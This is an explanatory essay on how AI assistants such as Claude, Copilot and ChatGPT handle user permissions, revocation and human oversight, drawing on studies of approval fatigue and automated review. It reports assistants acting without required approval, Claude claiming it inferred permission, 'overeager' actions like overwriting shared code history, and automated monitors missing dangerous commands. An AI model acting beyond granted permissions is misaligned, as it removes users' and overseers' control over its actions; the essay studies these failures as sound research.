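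Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes acted without asking. It created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence about the cause, but the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

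An email draft is a small thing, and someone who asks for one presumably wants it. But the user had no "always ask me" setting, so she had to block the tool to be certain it wouldn't run without her approval.

The gap was more serious in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for working with local files. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it if she returned to them. The app's warning implied that starting a new task would end the permission, but the old session kept it. As far as the researchers could tell, she could permanently revoke it only through the operating system's controls, where those existed, or by uninstalling the app.

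Suppose Maria gives Cowork access to her report folder in May to tidy up some file names. In July, when the folder contains the final figures, she reopens the May conversation to check what she asked for and types a follow-up. Cowork can then act on the July files under the May permission, which she has probably forgotten.

Codex, OpenAI's desktop assistant, asked the user for approval by default. She could turn on automated review instead, and turn it off again at any time. However, the setting applied to every tool in the session, so she couldn't use automated review for renaming files while still approving edits herself.

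ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode was the strictest of the five. It asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance, so users had no standing permission to withdraw. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the assistant works through a browser on a remote machine, they found no permission settings. The assistant did things without asking that needed approval in other modes, such as opening Gmail.

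The same company asked the user about everything in one mode and about nothing in the other. Michael and Roesner see this as part of a wider pattern in which users either answer a stream of prompts or hand the decisions to a model they can't inspect or adjust. They argue that frequent prompts can create the appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks.

Some of these results may already be out of date. Anthropic announced in October that it was making automated review the default in most of its apps, so users there should at least know that a model is approving actions for them. The announcement doesn't mention the two gaps that the researchers found. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automated review around the start of August. The researchers warn that commercial assistants change quickly and don't always behave the same way twice. They also tested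 access to email and folders rather than document editing, so their results are better evidence of how these companies handle permission in general than of how their assistants would treat a user's text.

A broader review found similar problems. In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhang and Wang examined 18 web agents, which are assistants that act on websites. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the review found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking them. It also found a gap between what users approve in the conversation and what the system then permits. For example, Maria might click "yes" to one correction and find that the assistant can now write to her whole account.

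### What researchers have proposed

Academic designs generally handle revocation worse than commercial products do. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, for letting users set an assistant's permissions. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help a user who wants to stop a long job that is going wrong.

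The other four, IronCurtain, AC4A, Progent and GAAP, show that revocation can work in quite different designs. AC4A lets people write their rules in ordinary language or choose them from a list. GAAP prompts the user, saves her answer as a change to the rules, and applies it to later requests without a model deciding each time.

Two more proposed systems learn from what the user allows or denies but give her no way to prevent or undo that learning. If Maria approved one edit to her summary because she was in a hurry, such a system could treat her decision as approval for similar edits later. Michael and Roesner object that a single decision may not fit every future circumstance. That seems right, especially for prose, where an edit that improves a rough draft can ruin a final version.

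The neglect of revocation may come from the problems the designers were trying to fix. Where they named a threat, it was usually an assistant that makes mistakes or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. A designer with that worry concentrates on getting the rules right at the start and gives little thought to a user who simply changes her mind about a well-behaved assistant. Twelve of the 21 systems try to save the user effort, and five of them ask her for no rules and instead predict from the task what she would want. Twelve enforce their rules predictably, so the same action gets the same answer, and eleven state the rules with mathematical precision, but no system does all three.

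Commercial products did better on this point, since most of the five let users change permissions over time. The comparison below gives each product's default and the smallest permission a user or administrator can revoke. The dates matter because several defaults changed during 2026.

| Product | Default | Narrowest thing that can be revoked | Does it last? | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
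| Word on Windows and Mac | Copilot edits directly on Copilot and Premium plans | Copilot's editing, with chat left on | Microsoft gives no duration | February to July 2026; support page undated |
| Word on iPhone | Copilot edits directly | Copilot's editing in the open document | No, editing returns when the file is reopened | Undated test |
| Copilot on stored files | Edited without explicit confirmation in one administrator's test | Work IQ as a whole, by the administrator | Not reported | November 2026 |
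| Copilot connectors | Asks before each change | Connectors, by the administrator | Not reported | December 2026 |
| Claude Code | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans | Editing of chosen files or folders, through a deny rule | Yes, unless an administrator's settings exclude the user's rules | August to late 2026 |
| Claude chat | "Needs approval" sometimes approved actions itself | One permission, by choosing "Blocked" | The study reports no lapse | May to July 2026 |
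| Claude Cowork | Asks for access to a folder | Nothing within the app once granted | Old sessions keep their access | May to June 2026 |
| Codex | Asks the user; automated review off | Automated review, for the whole session | Applies to the current session | May to June 2026 |
| ChatGPT chat | Asks before each action | The single action | No standing permission to withdraw | May to June 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Acts in a remote browser without asking | Nothing, as it had no permission settings | Does not apply | May to June 2026 |

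## Why should the user be able to withdraw it?

Many of these assistants come with no guarantee that a user's refusal will last beyond the current session or file. Four main arguments support giving users that guarantee: they are responsible for the work, they know about drawbacks that the software can't detect, their consent means little if they can't withdraw it, and rewriting can change their meaning or voice. The arguments don't all call for the same kind of control.

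### The user answers for the work

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether software should act for its users or help them act for themselves. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing, see the result immediately and can reverse it. Maes argued that people would have to delegate some tasks to programs that learn their preferences and take the initiative.

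Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can see what a system is doing and feel in control of it can take responsibility for their decisions. He worried that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would weaken that responsibility by making the computer seem responsible instead.

Shneiderman gave an example from one of the debates, which Alan Wexelblat photographed with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. The camera focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the photos were unusable. Shneiderman was willing to split the blame between himself, for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat, for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. If there is a mistake in the report, Maria can't count on her manager to divide the blame this way.

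Maes replied that people hand over work all the time without controlling the details. She wouldn't fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for repairs, and she didn't mind how the mechanic did the job as long as the result was satisfactory. By the same reasoning, Maria can be responsible for a report without controlling each sentence, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for articles that other people wrote.

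This is a good reply to anyone who thinks responsibility requires approving every edit, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to stop the edits, because a car owner can tell the mechanic to stop and an editor can take a story away from a reporter. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she also said that users must be able to bypass an agent and must never feel out of control. She concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a dull web page, while a false statement to a company's board can do much more.

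Maria could also meet her responsibility by letting the assistant edit freely and reading the report before she signs it. This works only if she notices what has changed and still understands the text well enough to defend it. Some evidence from programming suggests that understanding suffers. Salerno and colleagues report that Balepur and colleagues found that students using coding assistants were better at completing tasks at first but understood the code less well. The effect may be smaller for an analyst who knows her own figures, since students are still learning to read code.

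The argument from responsibility therefore supports a right to take work back, at least for whoever is actually responsible for the work. It supports that right less strongly for a writer whose employer has openly accepted responsibility for the wording.

### The user knows costs the software can't see

An assistant can rarely be certain that a user wants an edit, so someone has to decide how sure it must be before making one. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a way to calculate this. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a person's email in Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

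Horvitz compares four outcomes: the software acts or doesn't act, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Applied to editing, let G be the gain from a wanted edit, compared with leaving the text alone, and let L be the loss from an unwanted one. If p is the probability that the user wants the edit, then editing brings an average gain of p × G and an average loss of (1 − p) × L. The assistant should edit only when the gain is larger, which means when

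p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a wanted edit saves Maria 2 minutes, and the software's designers assume that an unwanted one takes her 18 minutes to notice and reverse. On those figures, an edit is worth making only if the probability that she wants it is above 18/20, or 0.90. An assistant that estimates the probability at 95 per cent will go ahead, with an expected saving of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 18, or 1 minute per edit.

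But Maria agreed the words "mainly because" with the finance director on the phone, and there is no record of the call in any file. If the assistant changes them, she will spend 18 minutes restoring the sentence and another 80 explaining the mistake to people who read the wrong version. That is a loss of 98 minutes, so the threshold should be 98/100, or 0.98. At 95 per cent, she can expect 20 such edits to include 19 good ones that save 38 minutes in total and one bad one that loses 98. Overall she loses an hour, or 3 minutes per edit, instead of saving the 20 minutes expected from the software's figures.

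A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Even if the assistant's predictions of what Maria wants became 97 per cent accurate, it would still be below the correct threshold and she would still lose a minute per edit. The mistake is in the estimate of L, which depends on phone calls, office politics and other things outside the file.

The loss can also change while the text stays the same. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when a person is deep in another task, and that failing to act does more harm when they are in a hurry. For Maria, the same edit might be worth allowing on Monday, when the report is a rough draft, but too risky on Thursday, after the director has approved it. She can withdraw permission then, and that doesn't mean she was wrong to grant it earlier.

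Revoking permission corrects the estimate of L crudely but effectively. Maria only has to recognise that the edits do her more harm than good, without measuring her loss in minutes. Blocking them cuts her average loss from 3 minutes to zero, but she also loses the edits that would clear the higher threshold. For example, an edit with a 99 per cent probability would still save her a minute on average.

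LookOut let users make a finer correction by setting the values of the outcomes or the thresholds themselves. If Maria could raise the loss to 98, her assistant would keep making the safest edits. However, few writers could choose sensibly between 0.97 and 0.98, and the setting would work only if users actually wanted 98 of every 100 edits that the assistant rated at 98 per cent.

Asking first is often better than either acting or doing nothing. Horvitz adds it as a third option, which creates two thresholds: the software does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between. Here are the average results for Maria when the probability is 95 per cent and she answers questions correctly.

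| What the assistant does | Minutes saved per edit if L is 18 | Minutes saved per edit if L is 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits without asking | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Asks, and the question takes 30 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Asks, and the question takes one minute | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leaves the text alone | 0 | 0 |

Asking Maria a quick question before each edit works better than banning edits, because she keeps the good ones and loses only the time it takes to reject the bad ones. If each question takes her more than 1.9 minutes, perhaps because she has to reread a page to judge the change, she would do better with no edits at all. Asking also helps less if she starts approving edits without reading them.

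But if the software decides when to ask, it will sometimes edit when Maria would much rather be asked. With a loss of 18 minutes in its calculation, the expected loss from editing is 0.9 minutes, which is less than the one minute a question takes, so it will edit. She needs a setting that makes the assistant ask regardless of its calculation. Returning it to marked suggestions would have much the same effect, and she could review those when she had time.

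According to Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026), users of Office 97 had to dig through the options to turn off its animated assistant, which kept offering the same tips to people who had declined them. The assistant incorporated prototypes from an earlier Horvitz project, Lumiere. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007. Office Watch is openly hostile to both the paperclip and Copilot, and an easier off-switch might not have saved a helper that also gave poor answers. Still, Horvitz's own design principles include giving users an efficient way to stop an automated service.

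### What if the user is the one who is wrong?

All this assumes that Maria estimates her losses better than the software does, and she may not. One bad edit could annoy her so much that she turns off an assistant that was saving her time. She could also keep one that was slowing her down. As Salerno and colleagues report, Becker and colleagues found that early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who thought the tools had made them more productive. The tools have changed a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time an assistant saves them.

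The best evidence on this comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well high-school students did on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants knew nine facts about each student and could get help from a statistical model. The researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

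In their third study, the researchers assigned each of 818 online participants a method for the first ten forecasts. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely were less accurate than those who had to accept them. For the next ten, participants chose a method. Those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely and 17.9 for those who could adjust them by no more than 10 percentiles. Because participants chose their methods in the second round, differences between the people in each group may explain part of that gap.

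So giving people more control can make their results worse. But the participants had no private knowledge to add, because the model used the same nine facts they did. Dietvorst and colleagues say that larger adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Maria's phone call with the finance director gave her that kind of information. The experiment is stronger evidence against overruling software on a hunch than against overruling it because the user knows something it doesn't. A test score also has a correct value, whereas the best wording of a report depends partly on what its author is trying to say.

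The same experiments give companies a practical reason to offer partial control. In the first study, with 288 people in a laboratory, only 32 per cent chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That rose to 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and to 76 per cent when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, with 816 people online, the increase was smaller, from 47 to 70 per cent. This suggests that people may be more willing to keep using an assistant's other features if they can turn off rewriting, although adjusting a forecast is very different from withdrawing a permission.

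In the second study, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles (68 per cent) as when they could adjust it by 10 (71 per cent). A company could therefore please its users with a control that does very little, so the popularity of a permission switch isn't good evidence that it gives users enough control.

### Consent that the user can't take back

When Maria grants a standing permission in May, she agrees to edits that nobody has written yet, without knowing much about how the assistant works. Salerno and colleagues found that even software practitioners understood assistants mainly through what they could observe and review, such as changes and logs, and were less sure about what happened internally. If the company lets Maria withdraw the permission in July, she can correct a decision that was a guess after seeing what the assistant does.

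The case is stronger when direct editing is on by default. Maria may never have agreed to it, and the company can only point out that she didn't object. Silence is reasonable evidence of agreement when a person knows what is happening and can easily refuse. If refusing is difficult or the refusal doesn't last, her silence may mean that she has given up. Salerno and colleagues warn that even repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

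However, people can validly consent to things they can't undo. Kasbah, a program that Maes described in 1997, sold second-hand goods for its users. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and sell within two months. Once someone buys the album, the owner can't demand it back just because she misses it, but that doesn't make her consent to the sale weak.

The difference is that the album's owner knew the lowest price she might get, and the buyer now has a claim to the album. Before the sale, neither fact would be much of a reason to stop her from recalling the program. A standing permission to edit is mostly like the situation before the sale, because the future edits don't exist yet and usually nobody has relied on them. If a colleague is waiting for the assistant to finish a job, Maria may owe him some warning, but that isn't a reason to leave the permission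 in place forever.

Kasbah's limits also show that revocation isn't the only way to strengthen consent. If Maria lets an assistant correct the spelling in one file until Friday, she knows roughly what she has agreed to, so being able to withdraw permission on Wednesday matters less. It matters much more if she gives the assistant open-ended permission to improve anything in a folder.

Users should be able to withdraw the permission without giving up the product. Employees often can't stop using it, and even for people who can, an all-or-nothing choice shows very little about what they accept. In the first forecasting study, 68 per cent of participants rejected the model when they couldn't adjust it, but only about a quarter did so when they could. Most people evidently had no objection to most of what the model did. Similarly, Maria may keep Word because she needs to write reports, without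 agreeing to let Copilot rewrite them.

A permission can pass the legal tests of consent and still be weak in this ordinary sense. The ordinary argument gives Maria a claim to stop further edits, but doesn't by itself entitle her to have last month's edits undone.

### Meaning, voice and ownership

Some rewriting does damage that a user can identify, as when "after" replaced "mainly because" in Maria's sentence. Changes of voice are harder to judge, because the same edit can harm one writer and help another. If an assistant removes repeated words, a novelist may lose repetition that was deliberate, while someone applying for a job in a second language may be delighted with the result. Human editors change writers' sentences too, and many writers are grateful, which counts against treating rewriting as a harm in itself. But a company can't choose one default that suits both the novelist and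 the job applicant, which is a reason to let users decide.

Experimental evidence suggests that people feel differently about text that an AI has written for them. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in July 2022, three of them with help from the language model GPT-3. Participants wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI versions, and received the fourth ready-made. They then marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

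People felt less ownership of text produced with any of the three AI methods than of text they wrote themselves. There was no significant difference between the three, so the chance to change 30 words didn't detectably restore the sense of ownership. People who felt more in control did feel more ownership, but the link was modest, and 10 points more control on a 100-point scale went with about 2 points more ownership. Most people still put their own name to text they felt belonged mainly to the AI, and only six or seven of the 30 participants credited it as an author with each AI method.

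A second study with 96 people compared AI ghostwriters with supposedly human ones and found a similar gap between ownership and declared authorship. The gap was larger for the human ghostwriters, which suggests that the discomfort isn't unique to AI. In both studies, the AI drafted the text rather than altering a postcard that someone had already written, so the results don't show how Maria would feel about a report that the assistant has gradually rewritten. Because she wrote the original, it might feel more like hers, or the loss might bother her more.

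Studies of programming are closer in one respect, because programming assistants change people's existing files. According to Salerno and colleagues, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers wanted clear limits on an assistant's authority and to keep control of consequential decisions. This is evidence of what programmers want, not of whether direct editing changes a writer's voice.

The clearest evidence on how AI affects a writer's voice comes from a study of autocomplete suggestions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some of them autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the writer paused,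 a short suggestion appeared in grey, and the writer could accept it with Tab, reject it or keep typing.

The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. Some began to describe their own food and festivals from a Western point of view, so the change went beyond which foods or celebrities they mentioned. The Americans also gained more in efficiency. Participants' style shifted even though they could refuse every suggestion and, after accepting one, had to type at least one character before the software offered another.

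If a writer revokes direct editing to protect her voice, the assistant's suggestions may still pull her writing towards its own style as she accepts them. Revocation does protect her from changes she never sees, such as the one to Maria's sentence, and it keeps her original in place until she decides otherwise. To protect her voice, she also needs to be able to turn off suggestions, at least while she is drafting.

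She might turn the suggestions back on after finishing a paragraph, when she has her own version to compare with the assistant's. That seems likely to help, but Agarwal and colleagues tested only suggestions that appeared while people were still deciding what to write.

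## Do people supervise assistants well when they are given the controls?

A permission prompt protects Maria's report only if she reads the prompt before clicking. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how people use the controls they already have, and most of the results are discouraging. Anthropic has used such results to justify having a second model handle routine approvals, so what the researchers measured matters.

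### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

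Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6 per cent. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that automated review allowed. Both therefore caught 137 commands, and 110 got past both.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
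| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A product that required both human approval and automated approval would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 143 for the human check alone and 937 for automated review alone. The human check added only six because testers rarely caught what automated review missed. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that automated review blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

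Some products already combine the two. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's own safety checks could block an action, which left the assistant with fewer permissions.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention because the requests keep coming. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of testers late in sessions. But if an assistant asked Maria about 60 edits in a row, she would probably give the last ten much less thought than the first ten, even if those were in the summary that the board reads.

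Anthropic sells the feature that did well in this test. The testers also had little reason to protect files that weren't theirs, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Maria would probably look harder at a command that deleted her own report, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

An earlier post about the same feature, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable result. In the company's tests, automated review missed 17 per cent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the assistant had taken more initiative than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Some of the 52 overeager actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions.

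In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Maria should be better than a second model at deciding whether a vague request covers a drastic action, since she knows what she meant.

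In that post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In its August announcement, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment is good evidence that automated review is better than inattentive people at spotting dangerous commands. It provides little evidence about attentive people, because so few of the testers seem to have been paying attention.

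### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Most requests are probably harmless, and someone who read every one carefully might approve just as many, so the figure is weak evidence that users supervise poorly.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, and it may be right. Maria will have an opinion about a plan to move her section on the north to the end of the report, but probably not about a request to run a file-conversion command. But a plan also gives her more to disagree with, and she may reject it only because she wants one step changed. Neither rate measures how many of the decisions were correct.

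Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

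These rates cover only flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of ordinary use. Suppose the safety system flags 1,000 manually approved sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If it flags auto-mode sessions more readily, the same amount of work might produce 2,625 flagged sessions, also with 63 serious cases. The rates would then be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. There is no evidence that this happened, but the percentages alone can't rule it out. Users also choose their mode, and some may choose manual approval because the job is risky.

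The same announcement has clearer evidence that people try to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Adding prompts to make users safer may therefore lead some of them to use a setting with no checks.

### Rules written before the work starts

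If prompts fail because there are too many of them, letting people decide in advance seems sensible. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which covered an inbox, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

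One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan assigned each action to its category beforehand, so software errors in sorting the actions could not affect the results.

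| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person, including setup | Overreach requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Automated review, then ask | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 133 of 199 (67%) |

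The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. They saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action, but the time they saved was small enough to be due to chance. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

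The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants during the day, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 go ahead, and "never" rules stopped the remaining 31.

Postponing decisions doesn't fully explain the result, because people who had to approve each action made all their decisions during the day too. The rule-writers also said yes more often when asked. If they had refused as often as the first group, they would have blocked about 150 of their 245 overreach actions (61 per cent), about the same share as the first group.

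Yan can't say why they were more willing. Part of the reason may be that those most opposed to an action chose "never" and so dropped out of the later prompts, leaving more agreeable people to answer. That can't fully explain the difference, because counting every route, including the "never" rules, 60 per cent of overreach went ahead in this group, against 40 per cent in the group that approved every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

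Some of this may not have been a failure. One of the overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule-writers who got that request approved it. Someone who knowingly accepts a helpful extra has arguably changed the task. Without the airport call, the approval rates are still 61 per cent for rule-writers and 32 per cent for the people asked to approve every action.

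Participants didn't always stick to the views they had given before the simulated day, when they answered questions about similar actions. Rule-writers later received 56 requests for things they had said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have stopped thinking about what they were approving.

Yan is the study's only author, and participants had no real money or messages at risk. Recruitment was random at first, but Yan later added people only to the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. In the original random sample, which included only 16 rule-writers, the differences were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant but the difference from automated review did not,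 so the study doesn't establish that rules protect people less than automated review.

"Automated review" also meant something different here than in Claude Code, because Yan's model never blocked anything. It allowed 8 actions and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach, and people then approved nearly half of those. If the model had blocked all 10, no overreach would have gone ahead, but the participant would have lost three required actions, including the ride to the airport. A model can flag every questionable action and still protect people poorly if the product leaves the decision to someone who tends to approve.

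Even so, the people in Yan's first group refused about 60 per cent of overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused less than 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Yan's 18 prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command in a coding session that might include more than 50 prompts. The comparison suggests that people do better with a few readable questions, but neither study varied these factors one at a time.

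### What people believe about their own checking

Many people know that their attention slips. Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

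More than three-quarters of the respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges more closely than others, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible, but it works badly for edits to prose. Every edit to Maria's report is a request to write, so she can't use that category to decide which edits to check more closely.

Careful reading may not be enough if the user doesn't know what a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants decided which personal data it could share to complete tasks such as booking travel. The researchers first asked them about privacy to make them more cautious, and warned them that the assistant might request data it didn't need.

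No participant got every decision right, and only 3 per cent never shared anything unnecessary. When the assistant presented unneeded data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2 per cent of the time if they believed the assistant, and about 38 per cent of the time even if they recognised that the task didn't need it. Much of the oversharing therefore came from misunderstanding the task, which reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't necessarily fix. Maria could read every word of a conversion command without realising that it overwrites the original file.

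People made mistakes by refusing requests as well as by approving them. They withheld their social security number in about 46 per cent of the cases where the task needed it.

Wu and colleagues wanted to ask people fewer questions by predicting their answers. Their system matched participants' decisions 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent when it made only its most confident predictions. Without a history of the person's earlier choices, it matched them 66.9 per cent of the time. But these figures measure agreement with people's choices, which could be mistaken.

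### Watching the work instead of approving each step

Users can supervise an assistant by approving its actions in advance, or by letting it work, watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users seem to move towards the second approach, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the assistant run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted the assistant in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is the stretch of work between the assistant starting and stopping.

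Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up on oversight, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newer users. They intervened nearly twice as often, but still in only about 9 of every 100 turns.

Some of the increase might not reflect extra vigilance. A user who approves each action can stop the assistant by saying no at a prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her only way to stop it mid-task. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with overreach. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per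 cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*SWE-chat* (2026) provides some independent evidence. It analysed coding sessions that developers had chosen to share publicly, and found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns. They pushed back far more often after the assistant had finished, following about 46 per cent of prompts. Only 59.4 per cent of the code that assistants wrote remained in the versions that users saved to their projects. These developers did supervise their assistants, but mostly by judging the result rather than stopping the work.

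Users may have judged the assistant's code less strictly when it wrote nearly all of the code. In those sessions, 65.0 per cent of the assistant's code survived, compared with 55.9 per cent when the human and the assistant shared the writing. The saved code also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. *SWE-chat* notes that a higher survival rate could mean better output or less scrutiny. The security flaws suggest less scrutiny, although the two kinds of session may also have involved different projects.

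Reviewing changes afterwards is easier in programming than in writing. Programmers can run the code to see whether it fails, and their tools usually list every changed line. Maria gets no error message when a rewrite makes a sentence claim less than she meant. She would also struggle to catch the change in progress. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*, so she would have to be watching at the time.

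### Poor reviewing and the power to revoke

People who are bad at reviewing an assistant's actions can still sensibly decide whether to revoke its permission. To review well, Maria has to spot the occasional bad action among dozens of good ones, often while she is thinking about something else. Revoking permission only requires her to decide once whether she wants the assistant to edit her report. Evidence that people supervise badly is therefore a poor reason for a company to stop them from overruling the software.

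The closest evidence on revocation comes from the "never" rules in Yan's experiment. They stopped all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, however tired or distracted the participant was, while "ask" rules led to refusals in only 66 of 199 cases. But the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required, and people chose "never" for just 16 of 140 rules. A switch that stops direct editing might therefore work very well for people who use it, but many might not use it. Yan's participants also chose their rules before they had seen the assistant work, whereas Maria could revoke permission after reading its edits for a month. She would be judging results, as the developers in *SWE-chat* seem to have done fairly actively.

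Poor reviewing actually makes revocation more attractive compared with asking first. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the edits were unwanted and each of those cost Maria 98 minutes. A 30-second question before each edit saved her 1.4 minutes on average, provided that she always answered correctly. Now suppose she approves every good edit but catches only a share c of the bad ones. The edits she misses cost her 0.05 × 98 × (1 − c), so her average saving is

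1.4 − 4.9 × (1 − c)

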